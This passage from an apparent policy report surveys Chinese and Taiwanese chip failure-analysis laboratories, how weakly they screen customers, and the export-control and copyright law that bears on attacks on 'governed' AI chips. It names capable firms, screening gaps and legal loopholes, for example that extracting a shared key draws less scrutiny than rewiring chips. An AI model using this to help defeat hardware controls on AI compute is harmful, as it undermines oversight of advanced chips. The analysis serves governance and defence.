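A firm counts as confirmed only if the evidence links the service to a laboratory in mainland China. A Taiwanese company's general catalogue is not enough, because the company may well keep its best instruments in Hsinchu, near TSMC.

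| Firm | Any chip failure analysis | Delayering and nanoprobing | Circuit edit at 7 nm or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinTech Nano | Confirmed | Confirmed | Offers circuit edit, no node |
| MA-tek's mainland branches | Confirmed | Possible | Parent offers circuit edit, no node |
| Sushi iST | Confirmed | Possible | Offers circuit edit, no node |
| MSSCORPS's mainland branch | Probable | Possible | Possible |
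| Giga Force, CEPREI, CTI, GRG Metrology, MTT | Probable | Not checked | Not checked |
| **Range among these nine, December 2026** | **3 to 9** | **1 to 9** | **0 to 9** |

WinTech Nano qualifies for the delayering and nanoprobing tier because it lists layer removal and transistor-level measurement among its tests and runs its most complete laboratory in Suzhou. MSSCORPS is not quite confirmed even for basic failure analysis, because the company sells both failure analysis and materials analysis, and a small foreign branch might offer only one of them.

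The last five names are candidates. Giga Force is a Shanghai laboratory company, and CEPREI is a state institute in Guangzhou. CTI, GRG Metrology and MTT are testing companies in southern China. The sources cited here don't establish which of the three tiers these five reach, so they raise the top of every range.

The best way to test these figures would be to check them against China's register of accredited laboratories, which none of them is based on. The register is kept by the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS), which is unrelated to the Washington think tank with the same abbreviation. Its assessors check whether a laboratory can carry out particular tests properly, and each entry lists the tests a laboratory is accredited for. WinTech Nano is accredited for more than 90 tests and writes that customers usually expect a laboratory to hold such credentials.

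The register should work well for finding laboratories that do basic failure analysis, since established ones have a commercial reason to be in it. It may work badly for finding those that do circuit edit, because accreditation covers tests and circuit edit produces an altered chip rather than a test result. A laboratory could be excellent at circuit edit without having an entry for it. The register also includes in-house laboratories, so somebody would have to check whether each one accepts outside work.

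The ranges cover only named firms, so the real total could exceed nine, and for basic failure analysis it almost certainly does, given the size of the market. For circuit edit at 7 nm or below, the real number is probably near the bottom of the range, and two or three firms is a reasonable guess. The work requires a recent, expensive instrument and an experienced operator, and even Eurofins FQL advertises nothing below 28 nm. WinTech Nano, MA-tek and Sushi iST are the most likely candidates because they already sell circuit edit.

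The number of firms matters to anyone who wants laboratories to refuse suspicious jobs, because a chip designer could talk to three firms individually but could hardly do so with several dozen.

### What the size of the market shows

The market-research firm QY Research estimates that the mainland market for third-party failure analysis and materials analysis was worth RMB 5.493 billion in 2025. WinTech Nano earned RMB 454 million from those services in the mainland, which it reports as a market share of 8.26%.

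There could still be far more than twelve firms, because most are probably smaller. If five firms were each as large as WinTech Nano, they would together earn about RMB 2.3 billion, leaving RMB 3.2 billion for the rest. That would be enough for 32 other firms averaging RMB 100 million each, or more than 100 averaging RMB 30 million.

The market estimate suggests that there are more firms in the industry than the nine named. Nine firms of WinTech Nano's size would account for only three-quarters of the estimated market, and MSSCORPS's mainland business, at least, is much smaller than WinTech Nano's. This is the main reason to expect several dozen firms at the basic level.

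However, readers can infer almost nothing about circuit edit from the total, because it includes materials analysis, and a laboratory can make good money from electron microscopy without ever rewiring a chip. The total may also count some work twice, because when WinTech Nano passes a test on to another laboratory, both firms may record revenue from the same job.

JW Insights, a Chinese semiconductor consultancy, forecast a mainland third-party market of RMB 12.55 billion for 2025, more than twice the estimate above. That would be about 27 times WinTech Nano's mainland revenue. The forecast covers semiconductor testing and analysis in general, so reliability testing may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. WinTech Nano cites the smaller estimate in its annual report, which makes its market share look larger, and the JW Insights forecast in its share-sale plan, which makes the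 opportunity look bigger to investors.

JW Insights also estimates that the global market was worth US$4.51 billion in 2024, of which the mainland's RMB 10.42 billion was roughly a third. It expects the mainland market to reach RMB 18.15 billion in 2027, so a count of firms made now may soon be too low.

### Expansion in 2026

WinTech Nano is planning a large expansion for its size. In April 2026 it proposed selling new shares to raise up to RMB 1.206 billion for two laboratories in mainland China, one in Singapore and an AI system for analysing test data. In August it dropped the Singapore laboratory and cut the maximum to RMB 1.034 billion, still more than its net assets of RMB 888 million at the end of 2025.

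The company explained the change in *关于2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案及相关文件修订情况说明的公告* (2026), a notice to shareholders. Chinese companies need official approval to invest abroad, and the company did not want the wait for approval to delay the share sale. It still intends to build the Singapore laboratory, using its own money and other financing.

| Project | Total budget, RMB million | Equipment, RMB million | Planned construction time | Main funding after August |
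|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qingdao laboratory | 505 | 288 | 2 years | Share sale |
| Suzhou headquarters | 473 | 412 | 2 years | Share sale |
| Singapore laboratory | 172 | 120 | 3 years | Own and other funds |
| AI system for test analysis | 82 | 39 | 3 years | Share sale |

The equipment for Qingdao and Suzhou would cost RMB 700 million (about US$100 million). MA-tek paid US$5 million for its most advanced electron microscope, according to the Taipei Times. At that price, WinTech Nano could buy about 20 such microscopes if export controls allowed it to import them, but it will need a mix of instruments, many of them cheaper.

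The money in Suzhou will go mainly towards transistor-level work. WinTech Nano divides its services into five generations, in order: circuit edit, scanning electron microscopy, transmission electron microscopy, nanoprobing and a fifth still in development. The Suzhou project concentrates on the last two, for customers with advanced processes and high-performance chips.

The investment therefore looks more likely to improve the company's ability to measure a chip's transistors than to rewire them. For governed chips, measuring transistors is closer to reading a secret than to disabling a control. However, the budget gives only a total for equipment, which could include new circuit-edit instruments.

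As of August, the share sale still needed approval from the Shanghai exchange and the securities regulator. WinTech Nano assumed in its projections that it would finish the sale by the end of October 2026, but stressed that this was not a forecast. If construction starts only when the money arrives, the mainland laboratories will be complete in late 2028 at the earliest. The company has reserved the right to start sooner with its own funds.

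The Taiwanese firms are expanding mostly outside mainland China. MA-tek has laboratories in Hokkaido, Kumamoto and Nagoya. Its chairwoman, Hsieh Yong-fen, expected Japan's share of revenue to rise from 10% in 2024 to about 15% in 2025, mainly because of Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company that aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027. MA-tek is also considering offering services in the United States in 2027.

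MSSCORPS wants its overseas laboratories to bring in about 35% of its revenue in 2026. Its total revenue target is at least NT$2.7 billion, so the overseas share would be around NT$945 million, twice the estimate for 2025. The company doesn't break this figure down between China, the United States and Japan. It has also looked for a site in Germany or the Czech Republic at the request of an important customer.

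If these plans go ahead, Chinese-owned firms will probably provide a growing share of the mainland's capacity. A foreign chip designer may find them harder to influence than MA-tek or MSSCORPS, which depend on TSMC and its customers for much of their business.

### What filings leave out

Private companies don't have to publish detailed accounts, so a small laboratory with one good ion-beam instrument and a skilled operator could be absent from every filing. Such a firm would add almost nothing to the market total, but it could be more useful to an attacker than a large company that only does microscopy.

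State institutes and universities are also easy to miss. CEPREI belongs to China's industry ministry and has no shareholders to report to. University centres often rent out time on electron microscopes and ion beams to help pay for them. Some Chinese public laboratories may accept outside orders for circuit edit, as Empa does in Switzerland. IHEP's instructions for adding contact pads show that Chinese research institutes need such edits, but not who carried them out.

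In-house laboratories are probably the largest omission. Foundries need failure analysis every day to keep their production lines working, and chip designers have laboratories too. These laboratories don't sell services to outsiders, so they belong in neither the count nor the market estimates, but some may be better equipped than any contract firm. The Chinese government could presumably ask them for help, so the number of contract laboratories is a poor guide to what the state could do. It matters mainly for attackers who would have to hire an outside laboratory.

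## How laboratories check their customers, from contracts, order forms and standards

Laboratories publish little about how they check customers, and most of it concerns payment and technical details. Nothing in the contracts, forms and investor documents of six companies requires customers to prove that they are allowed to have a chip analysed, or routinely requires paying customers to say what the results are for. A salesperson or engineer might still turn away somebody who wanted to attack a governed chip, but would be relying on personal judgement rather than a published rule.

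A laboratory could make four checks before accepting a job:

- **Identity.** Who is the customer, and is it acting for somebody else?
- **Right to the sample.** Does the customer own the chip or have permission to have it analysed?
- **Purpose.** What will the customer do with the result?
- **Suspicious requests.** Does anything about the job not fit the customer's explanation?

Asking customers about their right to the sample would mainly catch stolen or rented chips. Many honest customers send in chips that another company designed. For example, MTT, a testing company in Shenzhen, describes disputes over faulty chips that involve the companies using them. A carmaker in such a dispute owns the chip but not its design, and someone who bought an AI processor to attack it could truthfully say the same. For governed chips, the customer's purpose therefore matters more.

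### Eurofins EAG's contract

The most detailed evidence comes from Eurofins EAG's *Terms & Conditions* (2018), which must have been revised later because it cites shipping rules from 2020. Eurofins EAG agrees to work, "at our discretion", for "any entity requesting our services". The company can therefore refuse a job, but the contract lists no grounds for doing so.

The contract makes one exception, for customers who sign a separate agreement restricting which services Eurofins EAG performs for specific entities during specific periods. A chip designer might be able to use such an agreement to stop Eurofins EAG from editing the designer's processors for anyone else. However, the clause seems meant to keep the laboratory from working for named competitors, and it is unclear whether Eurofins EAG would agree to refuse such work for every other customer.

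By accepting Eurofins EAG's contract, each side states that, to the best of its knowledge, it can disclose its confidential information without violating anyone else's rights. The contract counts product samples as confidential information, so the customer's statement arguably covers a chip. This is the closest thing to a check on the customer's right to the sample. Eurofins EAG doesn't ask for evidence, and the clause is unlikely to deter a dishonest customer.

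Eurofins EAG is more demanding about chemical hazards. Customers must warn it of any dangerous substance in a sample and supply any safety data they have. The company has reason to ask, because an undisclosed hazard could injure its staff.

Eurofins EAG takes a looser approach to "deformulation", which means working out what a commercial product contains and is the closest thing in the contract to reverse engineering a chip. The company strongly recommends that customers look into patents, copyright and other law before they use the results, but leaves the matter to them. The contract has no clause on purpose or export control. It requires customers who visit the laboratory to obey all applicable laws, but has no equally general clause for those who send their samples by post.

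### Who vets whom

Customers vet laboratories much more carefully than laboratories vet customers. WinTech Nano reports that leading chip firms examine a laboratory's capacity, quality and technical level before they buy, and usually expect it to hold official accreditation. WinTech Nano itself keeps a basic information sheet on each customer and updates it as the customer's needs change. It sets credit based on how the customer pays, how much money it has, its reputation and their past dealings.

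A credit check could expose a shell company with no money or history. A well-funded front company might pass, and a customer who pays in advance doesn't need credit. The information sheet is harder to judge because WinTech Nano doesn't list what goes into it.

WinTech Nano's way of selling gives its staff other chances to notice something odd. The company finds customers through meetings, referrals and conferences, sells to them directly, and designs a test plan around each sample. Someone there therefore has to learn what the customer wants to find out, though not necessarily how the customer will use the answer.

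MA-tek asks for more information when it is paying for the work. MA-tek's *閎康產學合作計畫作業說明*, the rules of a research scheme that was due to run from 2021 to 2025, sets aside NT$20 million a year to subsidise university projects. Applicants must work at one of eight universities and be eligible to lead government-funded research, and MA-tek reviews every application. In a call for applications, MA-tek also reserves the right to ask for the detailed content and steps of an experiment so that it can agree the size of the subsidy. The company is evidently able to check identity and purpose, but it does so here to protect its money, and the scheme does not show what it asks ordinary customers.

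MSSCORPS's *MSS Investor Presentation 2026* (2026) advertises "strict PIP control" to protect customers' secrets. In Taiwan's chip industry, PIP usually stands for proprietary information protection. The company also says its results rest solely on the samples and information the applicant provides, but it doesn't mention any checks on the applicant.

The same presentation lists "IC Reverse", presumably reverse engineering, as a general failure-analysis service, so a customer who wanted to know how somebody else's chip works would be asking for a standard service. MSSCORPS also lists work on the back of 5 nm chips among its circuit-edit services, a newer node than the 7 nm chips EAG Laboratories has reported editing. Its Shenzhen branch opened in August 2025, but the company doesn't say whether it offers circuit edit there.

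The evidence on iST is too thin to support any conclusion about how it screens customers. In its recruitment sheet, iST describes itself as an impartial third-party laboratory recognized by two certification bodies, IECQ and TÜV NORD, but a recruitment sheet is unlikely to cover customer screening.

MTT is much smaller than WinTech Nano, with revenue of RMB 95 million in 2024. Its online quotation form has fields for the enquiry and for the customer's name, telephone number, company, region and city, but none for the sample's owner or the reason for the analysis. A salesperson may ask about these later. In its annual report, *2024年度报告*, MTT mentions adding a risk-control post to oversee finances, "sales compliance" and profit margins. Sales compliance could include checks on customers, but MTT doesn't say whether it does. Its discussion of threats to its reputation covers false or mistaken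 test data but not dishonest customers.

| Firm | Identity | Right to the sample | Purpose | Suspicious requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofins EAG | Contact form | Customer's own statement, without proof | None found | Free to refuse, no stated grounds | Eurofins EAG, EAG Laboratories |
| MA-tek | Subsidised academics only | None found | Subsidised academics only | None found | MA-tek, MA-tek |
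| iST | None found | None found | None found | None found | iST |
| MSSCORPS | None found | None found | None found | None found | MSSCORPS |
| WinTech Nano | Information sheet, credit assessment | None found | Technical needs only | None found | WinTech Nano |
| MTT | Name, telephone, company, location | None found | Open-ended enquiry | None found | MTT, MTT |

"None found" means that the documents in the last column contain no such check. The firm may describe one in another document or keep its procedures private. The entry is most informative for Eurofins EAG, because a firm would normally put a customer's promises in a contract. It is much less informative for iST and MSSCORPS. MTT alone is a poor guide to the several dozen firms that probably work in mainland China.

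University order forms are similar. 國立交通大學奈米中心's *聚焦離子束與電子束顯微系統（FIB/SEM）委託代工申請單/報價單* (2023), an ion-beam order form from a Taiwanese university, has spaces for the customer's supervisor, an outside company's registration number, and the material and thickness of each layer in the sample. The customer must also draw the area to be worked on. Like the Swiss laboratory Empa's checklist, the form gives operators the information they need to do the job well.

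### Laboratories that do ask

Testing laboratories in other fields ask their customers some of the missing questions, so asking them is evidently compatible with running a business. Element, an international testing company, uses its *Trade Compliance Questionnaire* to ask customers how an item is classified under American export rules and what system they will build it into. The customer signs to confirm that the answers are accurate, and the form has a space for an Element export compliance officer to sign. A chip laboratory could use a similar form to ask which product a sample comes from and what the customer plans to do with an edited sample.

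Ordinary contracts can also cover the customer's right to the sample. Southern Cross University's *ARL Terms and Conditions* requires customers of an Australian analytical laboratory to warrant that they have any permits, licences or permissions they need to possess and provide their samples. This is a firmer promise than Eurofins EAG's because it covers the sample explicitly and doesn't depend on what the customer knows. It is still only a promise, so its main value would be to make a customer who lies easier to sue and to give an honest but careless one a reason to check.

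*EAL Standard Terms and Conditions*, from the Saskatchewan Research Council's laboratory in Canada, addresses customer identity by referring to official lists of sanctioned and restricted parties, including the US Entity List. Checking a customer's name against these lists is easy, but it wouldn't identify a new company acting for a listed party.

### What accreditation requires

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation bodies, including China's, assess laboratories against it, and MTT bases its quality system on it. The 2017 edition has rules on impartiality and confidentiality but doesn't require a laboratory to check who owns a sample or what the customer wants to do with the results.

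The impartiality rules protect the accuracy of the findings. A laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure influence its results, and it must keep checking for relationships that might do so, such as a customer that also owns the laboratory. The rules do not address whether a customer's aims are good. The standard also does not oblige a laboratory to accept every customer, so a laboratory cannot use its accreditation to justify taking a suspicious job.

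Under the confidentiality rules, a laboratory must make a legally enforceable commitment to protect the information it obtains or creates during a job. If the law requires it to disclose any of that information, it must tell the customer, unless the law forbids doing so. The laboratory must also keep information about a customer that comes from someone else, such as a complaint, confidential between itself and the customer.

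Before accepting a job, an accredited laboratory must make sure that it understands the request, has the staff and equipment for it, and has chosen a suitable method. Its final report must normally identify the customer and the sample. This is a weak identity check, because a name and contact details are enough. Under the standard, an assessor would have no reason to criticise a laboratory that never asked about ownership or purpose, so accreditation is almost no evidence that a laboratory screens its customers, although it is good evidence of competence.

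### How confidentiality can protect an attacker

Honest customers have good reasons to demand secrecy. A designer's first samples can reveal a product months before its launch, and a failure report can show a rival what went wrong. Eurofins EAG limits a customer's information to staff who need it, makes every employee sign a confidentiality agreement, and promises to protect the information for five years. MTT's annual report names its main suppliers but refers to customers by number, because its contracts require it to keep their names secret.

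An attacker would get the same protection. If an engineer at Eurofins EAG suspected that a customer was trying to disable the control in a governed chip, the contract would allow the company to disclose confidential information when the law required it, normally after notifying the customer. It has no exception for voluntarily warning the chip's designer. A lawyer might argue that the design of somebody else's chip was never the customer's secret, but an engineer who spoke up on a suspicion alone would be taking a risk. The safest response would be to decline the job quietly, and the customer could then try another laboratory that didn't know about the suspicion.

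Laboratories could solve part of this problem by adding a narrow exception to their contracts that lets them report suspected theft or tampering to a designated contact. Honest customers would have some reason to object, since a false alarm could expose an unreleased product. The exception would be easier to accept if the laboratory had to speak to the customer first and could report only a short list of warning signs.

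Confidentiality protects customers less once an investigation has begun. Eurofins EAG normally keeps reports for at least three years and what is left of a sample for at least 30 days, unless the customer instructs otherwise on the sample. It also charges customers for answering subpoenas, so it expects courts to ask for its records sometimes. But an investigator would have to know which laboratory to approach, and that is hard to find out because customer lists are secret.

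### When a sample goes to another laboratory

Before WinTech Nano passes a test on to another laboratory, its purchasing department investigates that laboratory. Eurofins EAG also reserves the right to subcontract, and promises to send samples only to laboratories that meet its requirements. Neither company describes sending any record of checks on the original customer with the sample, such as a statement of the customer's purpose.

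Under ISO/IEC 17025, an accredited laboratory must tell the customer which work it intends to send to another laboratory and get the customer's approval, but it doesn't have to tell the second laboratory who the customer is.

The first laboratory may have checked only the customer's credit, but the second would be dealing with a familiar company in its own trade and might reasonably assume that it had already screened the customer. The first laboratory may also prefer to hide the customer's name from a competitor. A signed statement of purpose could accompany the sample without naming the customer, but the second laboratory would have to trust the first to have verified it.

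Sales agents create a similar problem. ACS Material, a supplier of laboratory materials, added ion-beam work on chips to its catalogue in May 2025 (*FIB & Microelectronic Device Debugging Services*, 2025). The company doesn't name the laboratory that does the work. If it uses an outside one, the engineers there may know only what ACS Material tells them about the customer.

### The case for trusting informal checks

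Engineers and sales staff may stop suspicious jobs even without a written procedure. The business depends on long relationships, so a stranger who wanted an advanced AI processor rewired would stand out, especially without the designer's layout files. Operators typically use these files to navigate the chip, according to EAG Laboratories' *Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable in High-Stakes World*. A stranger who had the files would still need a convincing connection to the designer.

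Some engineers would also recognise the chip. MSSCORPS has a special zone for AI clients in one of its laboratories near Hsinchu, and is expanding it with a company it describes only as a global leader in AI. Staff who handle that company's processors every week would probably notice if a different customer sent one in.

Laboratories also risk losing the trust of their main customers. In the last quarter of 2025, MSSCORPS earned 54.3% of its revenue from materials analysis for advanced processes, which it sells to foundries and their suppliers. Failure analysis of chips, the category that includes circuit edit, brought in 10.6%, or about NT$16.4 million a month (roughly US$520,000). Even at several times the usual price, an edit for an attacker would be worth far less to the company than the trust of one foundry. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to refuse, but the deterrent is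 weaker for an engineer who takes a bribe or for managers who believe that nobody will find out.

### The case against

Many laboratories serve far more customers than their staff could know well. WinTech Nano has had more than 2,000. MTT's five largest customers accounted for only 10% of its sales in 2024, and the largest for 2.4%. Losing any one chip company would do MTT little harm, so fear of such a loss can't restrain it as it might restrain MSSCORPS. MTT also finds customers through online marketing, and 61 of its 194 employees work in sales.

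Ordering can be impersonal at first. ACS Material's page *FIB & Microelectronic Device Debugging* lists opening a chip while keeping it working, connecting or cutting its wires, and adding test points, each with its own stock number. The page has a button for requesting a quotation and no questions about the chip's ownership or the purpose of the work. A technician presumably has to discuss the details before work begins, but that conversation may cover only technical matters.

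The size of an order is weak evidence that a customer is planning an attack. Eurofins FQL accepts circuit-edit jobs for a single chip. EAG Laboratories' *How FIB Circuit Edit can help during chip manufacturing shortages* describes growing demand for edits on large numbers of chips that customers would otherwise have scrapped. So a customer who wants the same change made to hundreds of chips could be salvaging a faulty production run.

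A chip is harder for a laboratory to recognise when it arrives as a bare die, without its printed package. Customers also commonly use different laboratories for different steps, and an engineer who only photographs a layer or measures a few transistors may never learn what the whole project is for. Confidentiality prevents the laboratories from sharing what they learn with each other.

Informal checks are probably strongest for circuit edit on a current AI processor, because few laboratories can do it, the operator needs a layout, and the customer has to explain exactly which connection to change. The checks are probably much weaker for imaging and delayering, which any customer might want and which reveal less about the customer's aims. An attacker trying to read a shared secret would therefore face less scrutiny than one trying to rewire many chips, at least until the work moved from general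 imaging to measuring the cells that store a key.

### Finding out what laboratories do in practice

A laboratory's documents are a poor guide to how it screens customers. One laboratory may have nothing in writing about screening but still phone every new customer and refuse the ones it doesn't like. Another may send out a long questionnaire and file the answers unread. Refusals aren't publicly recorded, so nobody outside the industry can tell how often they happen.

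A confidential survey would be a cheap way to start. Researchers could ask who approves a new customer, what evidence of ownership the laboratory accepts and how many jobs it turned down last year. They could also show each respondent a description of a hypothetical order and vary one detail, such as whether the customer has a layout file. Comparing the answers would show which details arouse suspicion. However, the most careless laboratories would be the least likely to reply, and people tend to describe the procedures they ought to follow rather than what they actually do.

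Test purchases would give better evidence. Researchers have tried them with companies that make DNA to order, some of which screen both the customer and the requested sequence. Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Many of these companies had publicly committed to screening, so their stated policies would have made their screening look much better than it was.

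Researchers could test how chip laboratories screen customers by sending some an ordinary request and others the same request with a warning sign, then recording who asked questions, who refused and who offered a price. Ending the test at the quotation would save money and machine time, but it would miss checks that happen when the sample arrives. To cover those, researchers could send a harmless chip made for the test, with the design owner's consent.

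Chip laboratories would be harder to test than DNA suppliers. A DNA order is a string of letters that software can compare with known dangerous sequences, but a request to cut one wire in a chip looks harmless unless somebody knows what the wire does. Each test would also require a plausible technical conversation, which would limit how many tests a research team could run.

If researchers asked 20 randomly chosen laboratories for basic services and all of them quoted without asking what the work was for, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such laboratories ask before quoting. This method wouldn't work for circuit edit at 7 nm or below in mainland China, where there may be only two or three firms. The result there would depend on which employee answered the enquiry, and a laboratory that had already detected one test might warn its staff to expect another.

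The researchers would have to deceive the staff they were testing, so they would need legal advice and ethical approval beforehand. Naming a laboratory that asked no questions would show attackers where to go, so it would be better to publish only totals and send each laboratory its own result privately.

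## What export-control and secrecy law requires of laboratories

A laboratory in the United States, Taiwan or mainland China does not automatically break the law by opening a chip without its designer's permission. Its legal risk is greatest when it knows the chip was smuggled, or when the customer has supplied stolen design files. American law also restricts sending an edited AI processor back to China, but it less clearly restricts sending back a secret read from one. Chinese law gives a mainland laboratory few reasons to refuse such a job and lets the state ask for the laboratory's help.

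### Smuggled chips under American law

The Export Administration Regulations, which the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, can apply to an American-designed chip wherever it is and whoever holds it. A laboratory in Suzhou can therefore violate the regulations without dealing with anyone in the United States.

The rule that best fits a contract laboratory is General Prohibition 10, which covers goods involved in an export violation. No one who knows about the violation may "store, use, loan, dispose of, transport, forward, or otherwise service" the item, according to the text quoted in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025). A laboratory that accepted a smuggled H100 would at least be storing it. If its engineers rewired the chip and sent it back, they would probably also be servicing and forwarding it.

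The guidance also indicates that BIS thinks the rule covers laboratory analysis. The guidance is about Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumes that somebody broke American rules in designing or producing these chips, because Chinese designers probably used American software, or a foundry used equipment based on American technology. But BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains such a chip "solely for the purpose of technical analysis or evaluation (such as destructive testing)" to find out what it can do. BIS would hardly need to promise this if the rule didn't cover analysis.

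The promise applies only to Chinese chips, so a laboratory that dissected a smuggled Nvidia processor couldn't rely on it. It wouldn't cover circuit edit either, because an edit is meant to return the chip to use.

A laboratory violates General Prohibition 10 only if it has "knowledge", which the regulations define to include awareness that a violation is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when somebody deliberately avoids the facts. A laboratory that never asks where a chip came from could therefore still violate the prohibition. The H100 has needed a licence for export to China since 2022, so a mainland laboratory that received one from a stranger would have good reason to be suspicious.

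Other Nvidia chips are harder to judge because some reached China legally. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective from 15 January, set out conditions under which BIS may license more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200. The buyer must have shown "sufficient security procedures", and an independent company in the United States must test the chip's performance. A customer with a licensed H200 could truthfully tell a laboratory that the export was legal. Tampering with the chip might still breach the licence conditions, but the laboratory would have to know those conditions to recognise a breach.

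BIS advises that, before handling a Chinese AI chip, companies ask their supplier whether the necessary licences exist. A laboratory could usefully add the same question to its order form for any AI processor.

A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also cut a foreign company off from American goods, which is probably the more realistic threat to a laboratory in mainland China.

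### Sending back a chip or a secret

If an American laboratory edited an H100 and returned it to a customer in China, it would be exporting a controlled chip and would need a licence, even though the customer had owned the chip all along. The same would be true of a laboratory in Taiwan, because the American regulations also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another.

A laboratory that destroys the chip to read it can send back only information. The regulations control information needed to develop or produce advanced AI processors, which could well include a reconstructed layout. It is much harder to argue that they cover a cryptographic key, because a key can't be used to design or make a chip. American export law may therefore be better at stopping a laboratory from returning modified chips than from returning a key shared by many chips, even though the key could be used against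 far more of them.

Licence requirements also depend on who the customer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy, and suppliers generally need a licence to send them anything covered by the regulations. The restriction applies to goods, software and technology rather than to services, so it would cover a laboratory that returned an edited AI processor to a listed company but might not cover one that only reported that a transistor leaked current.

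In September 2025, BIS extended the restriction to companies at least half owned by listed parties, which would have covered many shell companies. In November, it suspended the extension for a year, so a laboratory vetting a Chinese customer would now have to check whether the extension is back in force.

### Chip production, American staff and military samples

Since October 2022 BIS has also restricted support for advanced chip production in China. For processors, the rules cover factories that make chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, or with transistors that are not flat. Anyone who supplies such a factory with goods covered by the regulations needs a licence. Americans also need one to supply these factories with, or service there, many goods that the regulations don't otherwise cover.

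These rules could affect a laboratory that helps a Chinese foundry improve its 7 nm process. They would rarely affect an attack on a governed chip, because disabling a control in a finished processor doesn't help anyone manufacture chips. The exception would be a customer who wanted to copy the design and have a Chinese foundry produce it.

A separate rule on military intelligence comes closer. It bars American citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting military-intelligence organisations in China, and "support" includes "performing any contract, service, or employment" that they know may help. An American engineer in a mainland laboratory would therefore break the law by knowingly attacking a chip for the Chinese military's intelligence services, even if nothing crossed a border. The rule would not cover the engineer's Chinese colleagues.

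Military samples fall under different rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. An American laboratory needs the State Department's approval before it helps a foreign customer test, repair or modify a defence article. A commercial AI processor is not normally a defence article, so these rules matter mainly for chips designed for weapons and other military equipment.

### Digital locks and reverse engineering

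The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also forbids selling a service designed mainly for that purpose. Ordinary circuit edit has many legitimate uses, so the Act does not stop laboratories from offering it. A custom job to disable a licence check would be much riskier. A wilful offence committed for profit can bring up to five years in prison.

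However, it is unclear whether the act protects the controls in a governed chip. A chip that won't load its firmware without a valid licence arguably controls access to copyrighted software, but one that only reports its location doesn't control access to anything. Petrie's off-switch would stop data from moving around the processor, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as blocking access to a program.

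American courts have disagreed about similar cases. In 2004, in *Lexmark v. Static Control*, an appeals court ruled that a check on printer cartridges did not control access to the printer's software, since any owner of the printer could read it directly. Another appeals court ruled the same year, in *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, that circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. A third court rejected that requirement in 2010. Whether the requirement applies could decide a case about governed chips, because someone who unlocks a processor usually wants more computing power and may not copy any software.

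The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has exceptions for encryption research, for making programs work together and for security testing with the computer owner's permission. The Copyright Office also exempts good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, under rules it renews every three years. An academic studying a governed chip might qualify, but a customer who planned to run the unlocked chip probably wouldn't. Another exception covers work for American intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, so a laboratory could legally attack a governed chip under a government contract.

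Copying a chip's layout to study it is legal in the United States. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 allows people to reproduce a layout for "teaching, analyzing, or evaluating" the ideas in it. American trade-secret law also treats reverse engineering as a legitimate way to learn a secret. A laboratory that photographs every layer of a lawfully purchased processor therefore faces little legal risk, unless the customer has signed a contract forbidding it.

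The legal position changes if the customer brings a layout file stolen from the designer. Knowingly using a stolen file can be a crime, and a laboratory that accepts one from a customer with no connection to the designer will find it hard to claim it didn't know. Because the layout file also makes circuit edit practical, trade-secret law deters rewiring a chip more than simply imaging it.

### Taiwan

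Taiwan controls exports of "strategic high-tech commodities", which include technology as well as goods. Exporters need a permit, and sending controlled goods to a restricted destination without one can be punished by up to five years in prison. In June 2025 the government added 601 organisations, including Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC, to its list of restricted parties.

MA-tek, iST and MSSCORPS would have to consider these rules whenever they sent a chip, an instrument or controlled technical information from Taiwan to mainland China. An edited AI processor might need a Taiwanese permit, depending on its specifications and recipient. For an H100, the laboratory would need an American re-export licence whether or not Taiwan required a permit.

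Taiwan's secrecy laws carry heavy penalties, but they protect a foundry's secrets better than they protect a finished chip. Under the Trade Secrets Act, stealing a secret for use in mainland China can bring up to ten years in prison. In 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to create a more serious offence for "national core key technologies", with sentences of five to twelve years. The government's first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, includes chipmaking at 14 nm and below, and chip security.

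A laboratory employee who passed TSMC's process data to a mainland customer could face the heavier charge. An employee who passed on confidential details of a Taiwanese chip's security features probably could too. But under Taiwanese law, as under American law, taking apart a product one has bought is generally a fair way to learn how it works. These acts would therefore mostly not restrict work for a customer who brought an AI processor and no stolen files.

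The Copyright Act may be the bigger obstacle. It forbids breaking technical measures that restrict access to a work, or providing services to break them. It has exceptions for encryption research, security testing and reverse engineering. Applying it to a governed chip would raise much the same questions as applying the American act.

Taiwanese companies also need government permission to invest or enter into technical cooperation in mainland China. MA-tek and MSSCORPS would have needed it for their mainland laboratories. During the review, officials can ask what equipment and know-how a branch will have, but the review covers the investment, not each later customer. If the Taiwanese government were worried about attacks on governed chips, it could make customer screening a condition of approval. Adding that condition for a laboratory it had already approved would be harder.

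### Mainland China

China's main laws on exports, copyright and state secrets do not impose a general ban on analysing foreign chips. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers sensitive goods and technical data that leave the country or pass to foreigners. It could restrict what a mainland laboratory sends to an overseas customer, but it has little effect on work for Chinese customers.

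China's 2001 regulations on chip layouts expressly allow people to copy a protected layout for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court said that taking apart a product obtained through public channels is not trade-secret theft. A smuggled processor might not meet that condition, but a Chinese court seems unlikely to apply it strictly for the American government's benefit.

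A foreign chip designer's best argument against a Chinese laboratory rests on copyright law. Since June 2021, China's Copyright Law has forbidden anyone to break technical protection measures without permission or to knowingly provide technical services to anyone who does. In principle, a Shanghai laboratory that disabled a licence check could be liable to Nvidia. However, the law exempts security testing of computer systems, encryption research and government bodies carrying out official duties.

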